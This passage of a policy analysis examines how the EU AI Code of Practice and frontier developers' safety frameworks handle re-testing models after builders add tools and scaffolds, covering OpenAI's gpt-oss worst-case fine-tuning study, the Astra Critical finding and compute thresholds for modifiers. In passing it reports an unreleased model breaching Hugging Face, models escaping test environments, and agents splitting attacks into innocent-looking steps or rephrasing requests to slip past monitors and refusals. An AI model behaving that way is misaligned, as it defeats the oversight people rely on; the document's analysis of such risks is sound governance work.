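By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This list is similar to the assumptions of use in a car supplier's safety manual, but it goes to a regulator. The builder may never see the list, because signatories have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. CSET criticises the Code for allowing so little public scrutiny.

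Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their explanation. Examples include additional tools, more computation at the time of use, and changed integrations. To update the report, the signatory must repeat the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate. The Code therefore makes the provider responsible for re-testing, even if a builder made the change.

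The deadline depends on the kind of change:

| Change | When the new assessment is due |
|---|---|
| The provider adds code execution to its own service, which undermines its explanation | Before the change reaches the market |
| A builder adds a browser and memory, which undermines the provider's explanation | Within a reasonable time after the provider learns of it |
| A smaller change in the capabilities or tool access of one of the provider's most capable models | At the next six-monthly update, with some exceptions |

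The provider can postpone its own change until the tests are complete. But customers may already be using the builder's change when the provider hears of it, so the agent could be on sale for months before anyone tests it for dangerous capabilities.

The rule for deliberate changes makes more sense if it covers only changes by the provider. The builder hasn't signed the Code, and the provider can't finish assessing a product it has never heard of. A stricter reading is possible, because the rule doesn't specify who has to make the changes, and a model with new tools is still the same model under the glossary. On that reading, adding a browser might count as a deliberate change whoever does it.

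The chapter doesn't define a "reasonable time" either. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a new round of testing would probably take a month or more. Once the update is final, the provider has five business days to send it to the AI Office.

It's also hard to tell when the duty begins. Only the rival builder's agent disproved the provider's claim, but this isn't clear from the two product descriptions. Measure 1.2 helps because it requires lighter tests throughout the model's life. The provider defines the trigger points for these tests, for instance by time, computing budget or tool access. A provider could run its automated exercises whenever a customer combines code execution with long-term memory. This would cost much less than a full assessment and would probably have distinguished the two agents.

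### Whether it pays not to look

The condition that an integration be "known to the Signatory" applies only to integrations already in use for similar models. For these, it seems to reward providers for not asking what their customers build, because they then have fewer scaffolds to match in their tests. The condition doesn't apply to integrations planned for the model itself or to the abilities of misuse actors.

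Before testing, signatories must also gather outside information relevant to each risk, through methods such as web searches and market analyses, and use it to design the tests. After release, Measure 3.5 requires them to conduct "appropriate" monitoring of the model's capabilities, effects and affordances (which include the tools it can access), partly to determine whether the Model Report needs an update. A provider that deliberately avoided learning about builders' agents would therefore breach Measure 3.5.

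A provider that makes a moderate effort is harder to fault. Measure 3.5 lists example methods that signatories must take into account but needn't use, such as collecting user feedback, watching software repositories and forums, paying people who report flaws, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A signatory that sells its own agents must monitor the model inside them, but the measure doesn't require it to ask builders about theirs. Another rule requires a record of how the model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". A provider could do a respectable amount of monitoring and honestly not know about a builder's private library of exploits.

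This is a smaller problem when the model runs on the provider's servers. A builder's request then normally includes a description of the available tools, because the model needs that description to call them. The provider's logs therefore contain much of the relevant information, although privacy law and customer contracts may limit how the provider can use them. A provider of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, receives no such requests.

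Independent evaluators can find some of what the provider misses. For example, an evaluator who has studied commercial security agents could try scaffolds that the provider never considered. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing.

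On balance, the rule gives a provider some reason to search less thoroughly, but not to stop searching. Contracts could remove most of that incentive. The chapter's recitals (its statements of principle) mention agreements with downstream companies to share information about risks, so a provider could require anyone building a security-testing agent to declare the agent's tools before launch. The Code encourages such agreements but does not require them.

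### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a worst-case test in 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Once people have downloaded the weights, a provider can't cut off their access or restore safeguards they remove. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model.

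Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computation, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained copies of the larger model as that attacker might. They trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and to score as high as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using a browser and a command-line terminal. OpenAI didn't release these versions.

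The main comparison was with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a "High" model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open-weight models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best open-weight model, though often only slightly, and it still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing and from using the browser, so tools can matter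 for biological risk as well, at least on written tests.

In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises only slightly. The gain could be due to chance, and the scores stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Additional methods, such as letting the model choose among several proposed actions, added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

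OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model hadn't reached High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss.

The study tested changes to the weights much more thoroughly than changes to the scaffold, which are the changes an agent builder is most likely to make. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic. They mention several things that might raise scores, including scaffolds that track progress and delegate tasks, specialised security software, and combinations with other models. They briefly tried some scaffolding for cybersecurity, but it barely helped. However, the model often failed because it managed its time badly, mishandled tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, and builders design scaffolds to prevent these failures.

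Wallace and colleagues claimed that gpt-oss is below the danger level, and that it adds little to what people could already do with existing open-weight models. A sufficiently good scaffold could refute the first claim. The second is more likely to survive, because a scaffold that helps gpt-oss will often help its competitors as well. The comparison also tended to exaggerate what gpt-oss adds, since the other models didn't get the same additional training. But the second claim is less useful for safety because, as Wallace and colleagues warn, a series of releases could each add only a little and together reach a dangerous level.

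### What the outside review found

OpenAI asked METR and others to review the study's method before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. In response, OpenAI added training material closer to one of its biology tests, corrected a version of that test that had overestimated performance, and described its imagined attacker more precisely.

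OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to state clear criteria for the High level. It first answered that it decides through a "holistic process", and later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them with METR. Not knowing these thresholds makes the comparison with o3 less reassuring, because METR describes o3 as close to the High level and notes that it had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. Without the threshold *t*, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the margin or tell a builder how many points its scaffold can safely add.

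The Code is stricter on this point. It requires measurable risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities, and the AI Office sees the unredacted document that contains them. The provider still chooses where to set the tiers, and builders may see only a summary.

METR's review was also narrow in scope. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve the published account, and recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI's test assumed an attacker with limited resources, so it wouldn't have covered METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. EU guidance might treat the start-up as the provider of a new model if the retraining used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

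### Unforeseeable scaffolds and the cost of testing

No provider can foresee every scaffold, and the gpt-oss study didn't try the stronger types that its authors had read about. The Code calls for providers to match the methods that people already use, leave a margin for other methods, and reassess when a builder's results exceed expectations. This is reasonable, but the margin may have to be very large. For example, to cover a gain as large as Astra's 37 points on puzzle games when the danger level is 40%, a provider would need its model to score no more than about 3%.

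Worst-case testing can therefore support an inability claim for a model that is far below the danger level. For a model near that level, a realistic safety margin will usually rule the claim out. The provider can still release the model if its safeguards are good enough, but someone must then check whether a builder's scaffold weakens those safeguards, which can't be determined from a high capability score.

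Another objection is that one company pays for the testing while others profit from the scaffolds. The Code requires the provider to commit enough computation, staff and time to the evaluations, and usually to use outside evaluators. An unsigned position paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that overly complex provisions would draw on "finite risk management resources" without clear added value. Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, found the final Code simpler than the early drafts but still called its testing duties very broad and vaguely worded.

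The companies the drafters had in mind can probably bear the cost. Brundage judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly meet the most intensive requirements, although he added that this didn't mean all was well. It's also cheaper for one provider to test long memory and code execution once than for fifty builders to do so separately, each with less access to the model. The provider can recover the cost through its prices.

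This reasoning fails for additions that only one builder uses. If the provider has to recreate one customer's exploit library to test it, its other customers help pay for that customer's product. The burden could also spread to smaller providers. The chapter's chairs warn that hundreds of models may pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years unless the Commission changes the threshold or applies it differently. The Code lets small companies report in less detail and ask the AI Office for support, but Appendix 3.2 sets no lower standard of elicitation for them.

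### The case for testing only the model

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission that names no author, objected that the Code was extending into areas it should not cover at all. The submission is in the German parliament's lobby register and concerns the draft that the Commission published on 19 December 2024. CCIA, a technology industry association, complained the same day in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that this draft revived ideas lawmakers had rejected, such as mandatory third-party assessment.

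The submission proposes confining the Code to practices that providers can implement "exclusively at the model layer". By its account, the draft would have required providers to evaluate a model for all existing and future deployments relevant to a risk. It proposes deleting this duty and having model-level testing work alongside the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover the finished product. It would also limit providers' monitoring duties to receiving, investigating and acting on reports from the companies that build and use AI systems. It argues that closer monitoring raises privacy problems and may conflict with the obligations of customers in regulated industries.

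Someone closer to the deployment does have to assess what the utility's agent can reach. But every test score depends on a scaffold, even if it is only a plain chat window. Testing "at the model layer" would therefore let the provider choose a weaker scaffold than its customers use and base its safety claim on the lower score.

The rules for high-risk systems would also leave large gaps. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and that most of the Act's substantive duties for systems apply only to those that are high-risk. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For now, if a provider tested only the model, often nobody would be required to assess the agent built on it.

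The final Code partly accommodates the objection. Its recitals state that the chapter is for providers of models, not for AI systems, but that the assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computation available to it. Providers have to match only the integrations that are planned, considered or known, a narrower duty than the submission describes. The Code still requires monitoring beyond the handling of reports. Otherwise, "known to the Signatory" would mean little more than "reported to the Signatory", and a builder has no commercial reason to report that its product has made a model more dangerous.

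### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls as examples of these powers. The powers also apply to companies that haven't signed the Code, because they must still comply with the Act.

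Requests for information make it riskier for a provider to feign ignorance. Signatories already have to keep records of their evaluations and known integrations and show them to the AI Office on request. The Commission can now back such a request with its legal powers. If a provider says it had never heard of the rival's security agent, the Commission may find evidence to the contrary in the provider's customer correspondence or server logs.

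With access to the model, the Commission can check an inability claim by putting the model into a stronger scaffold than the provider used and seeing whether the score stays below the danger level. This requires people skilled at elicitation. In 2025 the chapter's chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit them faster and on better terms. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide.

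A recall is a strong but crude way for the Commission to apply pressure. If the danger comes from one builder's exploit library, recalling the model would also take it away from every builder whose scaffold did not add to the danger. The Commission will probably prefer that the provider restrict access or add safeguards, both of which the Code already requires when a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

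## What frontier developers promise about re-testing

The Code of Practice leaves much of the detail to a document that each signatory writes for itself. Several large developers published such documents before the Code existed, usually calling them frontier safety policies or frameworks. A framework names the capabilities that worry the company, sets the level at which each makes a model too dangerous to release without safeguards, and describes how the company will test for them. METR proposed the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework. METR (2025) found that four more had since joined them and that twelve companies had published one.

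METR's survey found that companies typically evaluate their models during training, before deployment and after deployment. Testing after deployment matters most to the utility in the running example, because that is when the builder adds its scaffold. The utility would want to know how hard the developer tries to elicit dangerous capabilities, and with which tools. It would also want to know what makes the developer test again, whether a customer's scaffold can trigger a new test, and what the developer expects of its customers in return.

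METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies, but companies revise them so often that any comparison is soon out of date. For example, it lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

### What OpenAI promises to test with

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" level, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which requires them even during development.

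OpenAI intends its tests to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could elicit from the model. Testers therefore use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". They also adjust their methods to the access outsiders will have, so they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

However, a scaffold can be available to one party and not to another. The rival builder's scaffold, which lifted the model from 22% to 47% in the earlier example, may be a trade secret that OpenAI's testers have never seen. They could keep their promise and still report 22%. The word "presently" also limits the promise to scaffolds that existed on the date of the test, but the set of scaffolds, *S*, grows afterwards.

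OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in the world, because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving, and it takes this uncertainty into account in its assessments. This is the right way to read a score, but a claim that a model cannot do something needs an upper bound. Only the safety margin can turn the lower bound into an upper bound, and OpenAI's framework gives no figure for that margin.

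Some of the capability levels mention tools in their definitions. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. One of the two ways to reach Critical in biology is that someone can connect the model to equipment that completes the whole process of making a threat. A provider can't show that a model is below these levels by testing it in a plain chat window. The High level in cybersecurity doesn't mention tools, but it includes automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", which in practice takes a scaffold and is very close to what a good security-testing agent does.

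OpenAI kept only half of the promise in its gpt-oss study, published a few months after this version of the framework. Wallace and colleagues did the fine-tuning that the framework requires before a model's weights are released, but they used basic scaffolds, not the best available.

The framework also helps explain why OpenAI first told METR that it judged the High level through a "holistic process" and later mentioned thresholds set in advance. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand for its automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, then weighs the results together with wider evidence to decide whether a model has reached a level. The builder of an agent can't easily reproduce this decision, even with the same tests, because it depends partly on the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal OpenAI committee that reviews the results.

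### When OpenAI tests again

The framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a dangerous level whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in a Safeguards Report, its written case that the protections are good enough. OpenAI gives four examples of what this covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, including major agents that OpenAI uses only internally
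- a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, if the change means that the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies
- a small update, or a distilled model (one trained to imitate another), that turns out unexpectedly capable

Under this list, an agent can need an assessment even when the model inside it is old. The third item also requires OpenAI to reassess an unchanged model when the company changes what people can do with it. The framework's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features.

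All of these are things that OpenAI does. Nothing on the list is an obvious description of another company's product, and an agent that a customer builds isn't normally an OpenAI deployment. Applied to the security-testing agent, the rules would probably work like this:

| Change | Does OpenAI have to reassess? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI launches its own security agent, far better than earlier ones | Yes, unless existing safeguards already cover the risk |
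| OpenAI adds long-term memory for all customers | Yes, if the feature is significant enough to make the old report inapplicable |
| The builder writes its own memory file and adds an exploit library | Not expressly |
| Builders everywhere adopt a much better type of scaffold | OpenAI watches for this and reassesses its evaluations "as needed" |

The second and third rows may describe the same capability. If OpenAI sells memory as a feature, it has to ask whether its report still applies, but a builder who gets the same effect with a text file doesn't trigger that review. The difference makes sense because OpenAI controls its own features and not what builders add, but it doesn't show which system is riskier.

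Only the commitment in the last row clearly takes customers' scaffolds into account. OpenAI monitors for new elicitation techniques, but its promise to reassess "our evaluations" leaves unclear whether it will repeat the tests on models already on sale or only improve the tests for the next model, a difference that would matter a lot to a builder.

Even for OpenAI's own changes, the trigger is partly circular, because someone has to decide whether a new feature makes the old report inapplicable before anyone runs the tests that would show it. Feature lists are a poor guide to gains, as the two builders' nearly identical products showed. The fourth item has the same problem, since nobody learns that an update is unexpectedly capable without measuring it. When it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

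OpenAI could sensibly run its automated tests whenever the question of re-testing arises. It designed them for frequent releases, and reserves slower work, such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, for "deep dives" that check the automated tests. If a partner supplied its scaffold, OpenAI could run the same tests inside it and look for a score near the indicative threshold. The framework doesn't require this for customers' agents, but it doesn't prevent it.

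None of the four examples sets a date for re-testing. Even if scaffolds improved for two years while a model stayed on sale unchanged, the model would not come up for assessment unless OpenAI noticed the improvement and thought it mattered.

### Margins and the conditions for a lapse

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties. It is both the public summary of the safety framework that the EU's Code requires and the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document applies the relevant parts of it in public form.

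The two documents define the harm differently. The Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack on one regional utility could easily meet the lower threshold and fall well short of the higher one. A claim that a model can't cause such harm may therefore leave out a harm that the other document includes, so a builder should check which definition the claim uses before relying on it.

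The newer document also commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety margins", which it illustrates with past decisions rather than a number of points. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that the model had.

This practice can take the place of some re-testing. The agent described earlier solved 32% of fifty tasks, with a confidence interval of 13 points either way and a danger level of 40%. Because the interval extends past 40%, a provider following OpenAI's approach might treat the model as already dangerous and apply the safeguards. A later scaffold that reached 47% wouldn't then prove the provider wrong, because the provider would no longer be claiming that the model lacked the capability. The drawback is that harmless models get restricted too, which will affect a security company with honest customers.

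OpenAI also commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may fail, following the Code's requirement for the Model Report. This commitment does not include giving those conditions to builders. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the evaluations in each category and the reasons for releasing major models, with redactions where needed. A builder may learn roughly what OpenAI tested from this, but also needs the list of conditions to know which tool would invalidate the conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

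A scaffold can also undo the reasons for thinking safeguards are adequate. OpenAI lists several claims that a Safeguards Report might include about a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously and that it lacks the permissions or persistence to do the harm. The builder's loop, command line and memory file supply that autonomy, access and persistence. Claims about malicious users depend on other facts, such as whether the model refuses, monitors catch misuse, and the people with access are trustworthy. OpenAI promises to review whether safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. That evidence could presumably come from a customer's product as well as its own.

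### After a model reaches the Critical level

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, before making that update, it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way. An incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also prompted the rewrite.

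After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was Critical under the existing framework. In a description relevant to agent builders, OpenAI says that "with the right tools and access", Astra can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

This claim comes with its conditions and says that the model can do something, so a better scaffold can't refute it. It largely settles whether Astra could attack a water utility, but someone still has to re-test whether the safeguards work inside each builder's product. That includes checking whether the monitors can detect an attack that an agent splits into a hundred innocent-looking steps, or whether a model that refuses a plain request still refuses when the scaffold rephrases it as routine maintenance.

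OpenAI already treats tool access as a reason for stronger protection inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then required a new monitoring system for any training or evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra looked as if it might be Critical, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

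Monitoring of this kind could partly stand in for re-testing a customer's agent, since it observes the model working inside the real scaffold. In the running example, however, the monitor would have to distinguish the utility's authorised test from the engineer's attack on the neighbouring company, which is hard because both involve breaking into systems. Monitoring also detects a dangerous use only after it has begun, while a test can find the capability beforehand.

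The later documents focus on OpenAI's own research and releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and mentions that a framework to codify the practice is being prepared. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external use. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the protections suit the model's capabilities and its access.

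OpenAI is right to look at access, but external deployment is the last of its three stages, and the builder extends the model's access after that. The utility extends it again when it connects the agent to the machines that control the pumps. Ideally, a review based on access would have some way to cover these later changes. It's understandable that OpenAI started with access inside the company, since the rewrite began with models escaping from its own test environments.

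### Anthropic's fixed intervals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required new evaluations every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that also counts better algorithms. The quarterly tests were meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, since scaffolds can improve while the model stays the same. The second version, in October 2024, lengthened the interval, requiring a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable on automated tests or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better measure of how much those methods added.

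The advantage of re-testing on a fixed schedule is that the developer doesn't need to know the rival builder exists, and it gains nothing by not asking. With a six-month interval, a builder's new scaffold is on sale for at most six months before the next round of tests, and for three months on average if launches are spread evenly over the year. That's slow for a dangerous product, but the triggers in OpenAI's framework set no limit on the delay.

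A fixed schedule also makes the developer repeat tests when nothing has changed, and a scheduled test can still miss capabilities that a better scaffold would reveal. If Anthropic had run the same harness every six months, it would have tested the same model under the same conditions and learned almost nothing. The rule worked only if the testers used the newest methods each time.

A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also had a form of safety margin. Anthropic could release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If they had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards and do a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones. A safety margin works well with regular re-testing because it only has to cover the gains that can build up before the next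 test.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, explaining that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years and wanted more transparency and accountability in its decisions (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports. Anthropic moved the AI Safety Levels, which had structured the earlier versions, to an appendix of notes. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July with the same main parts (Anthropic, 2026).

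The policy still has a section on timing, but it now covers the Risk Reports. The old interval called for a new assessment of the model, whereas a report brings together whatever evidence the company has. A regular report could serve the same purpose if the company repeated the elicitation with current scaffolds each time, but it could also accurately cite old scores. For someone relying on the report, the dates and scaffolds of the underlying tests matter more than the date of the report itself.

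The new policy adds a procedure for external review, which the calendar never included. It sets rules for how reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what their reviews contain. An outside reviewer who knows the market for agents might well ask why the tests left out a kind of scaffold that customers already use.

Regulation has brought back part of the old fixed schedule for re-testing. Under the Code of Practice, providers of the most capable models have to take smaller changes into account in six-monthly updates, and Measure 7.6 covers changes that undermine a provider's case that its model's risks are acceptable. The Code protects builders better than a company's own policy does, because a company can revise its policy several times in half a year but can't revise the Code alone.

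### How the other companies differ

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind says the framework aims to detect when a model reaches a dangerous capability level "throughout the model lifecycle", a phrase broad enough to include the years after release, when builders do their work. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. On that view, a builder has to trust Google to decide whether the builder's scaffold has changed enough to matter.

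Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's earlier framework in April 2026. It outlines how Meta manages and prepares for capabilities that could cause severe, large-scale harm, and concentrates on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a safety report on its model Muse Spark. The company's wider vision is "personal superintelligence" that people direct towards whatever they value. Users of such a product are meant to change the conditions of use, so the tests have to allow for those changes from the start.

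xAI (2026) makes the most candid statement on the subject. In its framework, which took effect on 30 June, the company says that models have a large and growing range of applications, and that it's difficult to anticipate and model everything the public might do with them. If that's true, no developer can list every member of *S*, but that doesn't justify assuming that customers will use the model the way its testers did.

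Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) aims to identify highly capable models before risks emerge. It places no requirements on less capable models, which fall under the company's general AI programme. This saves effort but depends on sorting models correctly. A model can look weak on its own and do much better with tools, as Toolformer did with a calculator and a search engine, so a sorting test without good tools would put some models in the wrong programme.

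Microsoft's general programme does include reviews of individual products and features. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 such reviews for generative AI between July 2025 and June 2026, along with more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, and says that Microsoft expanded its evaluation and red-teaming of agentic systems. Reviewing each product and feature is close to what the running example needs, since the new capability appears in the agent. However, the requirements behind these reviews apply to what Microsoft itself develops and deploys, and the number of reviews doesn't show how hard the reviewers tried to elicit capabilities.

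Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is meant to keep the models it develops from exposing capabilities that could create severe risks. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon describes testing its Nova models against the safety framework's thresholds with "maximal" capability evaluations. This is worst-case testing in principle, but the strength of the commitment depends on whether "maximal" includes the kind of scaffold that a specialist builder would write.

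| Company | Document | Date | Point that bears on re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | Best available scaffolds; new assessment for its own agents and changed deployment conditions |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Safety margins; a record of foreseeable conditions that would undermine its case |
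| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Risk Reports with rules on timing and external review |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Detection of dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | April 2026 | Three areas of catastrophic risk |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | June 2026 | Acknowledges that it can't easily foresee every use |
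| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Frontier requirements only for highly capable models |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | In use by July 2025 | "Maximal" capability evaluations of its own models |

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, 2025) reports Amazon's evaluation of the model under the company's framework. It concludes that Nova Premier is safe for public release, in line with the commitments Amazon made at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and attaches no condition about tools or scaffolds. Amazon also promises to keep improving its evaluations and safeguards as people identify new risks and capabilities. Those improvements will help with later models, but the promise doesn't commit Amazon to re-testing Nova Premier.

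OpenAI's statement about Astra, by contrast, mentions tools and access in the same sentence as the finding. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company that announces a dangerous ability has every reason to explain what it takes to produce it. But builders rely on the reassuring conclusions, so those most need their conditions spelled out. The developer could easily add a sentence such as "we tested with code execution and a browser, without memory between sessions," and the builder of the security-testing agent would then know that the evidence doesn't cover its product.

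## When a change counts as a new model or system

The developers' policies mostly cover changes that the developers make themselves. When a customer makes the change, the customer's legal duties depend on whether it has only used the model or has made something new, for which it is responsible as a provider. EU law sets one threshold for models and another for the systems built on them, and American legislators have written several more. The rival builder in the running example, whose scaffold raises the model's score from 22% to 47%, stays below nearly all of these thresholds.

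### A third of the original training compute

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that alters somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call such a company a downstream modifier. It becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the guidelines add an indicative criterion based on computation. If *C* is the computation that went into training the original model and *m* the training computation for the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when:

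*m* > *C* / 3

Suppose the provider in the running example trained its model with 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training). The threshold is then about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 17 times the amount at which the Act presumes a model has systemic risk. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%, so in practice the threshold could lie between about 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

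Developers often keep *C* secret. For a modifier who can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed figure. For models with systemic risk, this is the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. For others, it is 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's own indicative threshold for calling a model general-purpose:

| What the modifier knows | Threshold for becoming a provider |
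|---|---|
| The original took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Figure unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a third of 10²⁵) |
| Figure unknown, any other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (a third of 10²³) |

For this model, the fallback is one-fiftieth of the real threshold. A company that retrained it with 10²⁵ FLOP would become a provider if it had no way of knowing *C*, but not if the developer had published it. This result is odd, but it will rarely matter soon. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

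Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either threshold. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The real threshold is almost 280,000 times that amount, and the fallback is over 5,000 times. To reach the real threshold and become a provider, the company would need about 28 trillion tokens, roughly what a developer might use to train a large model from scratch.

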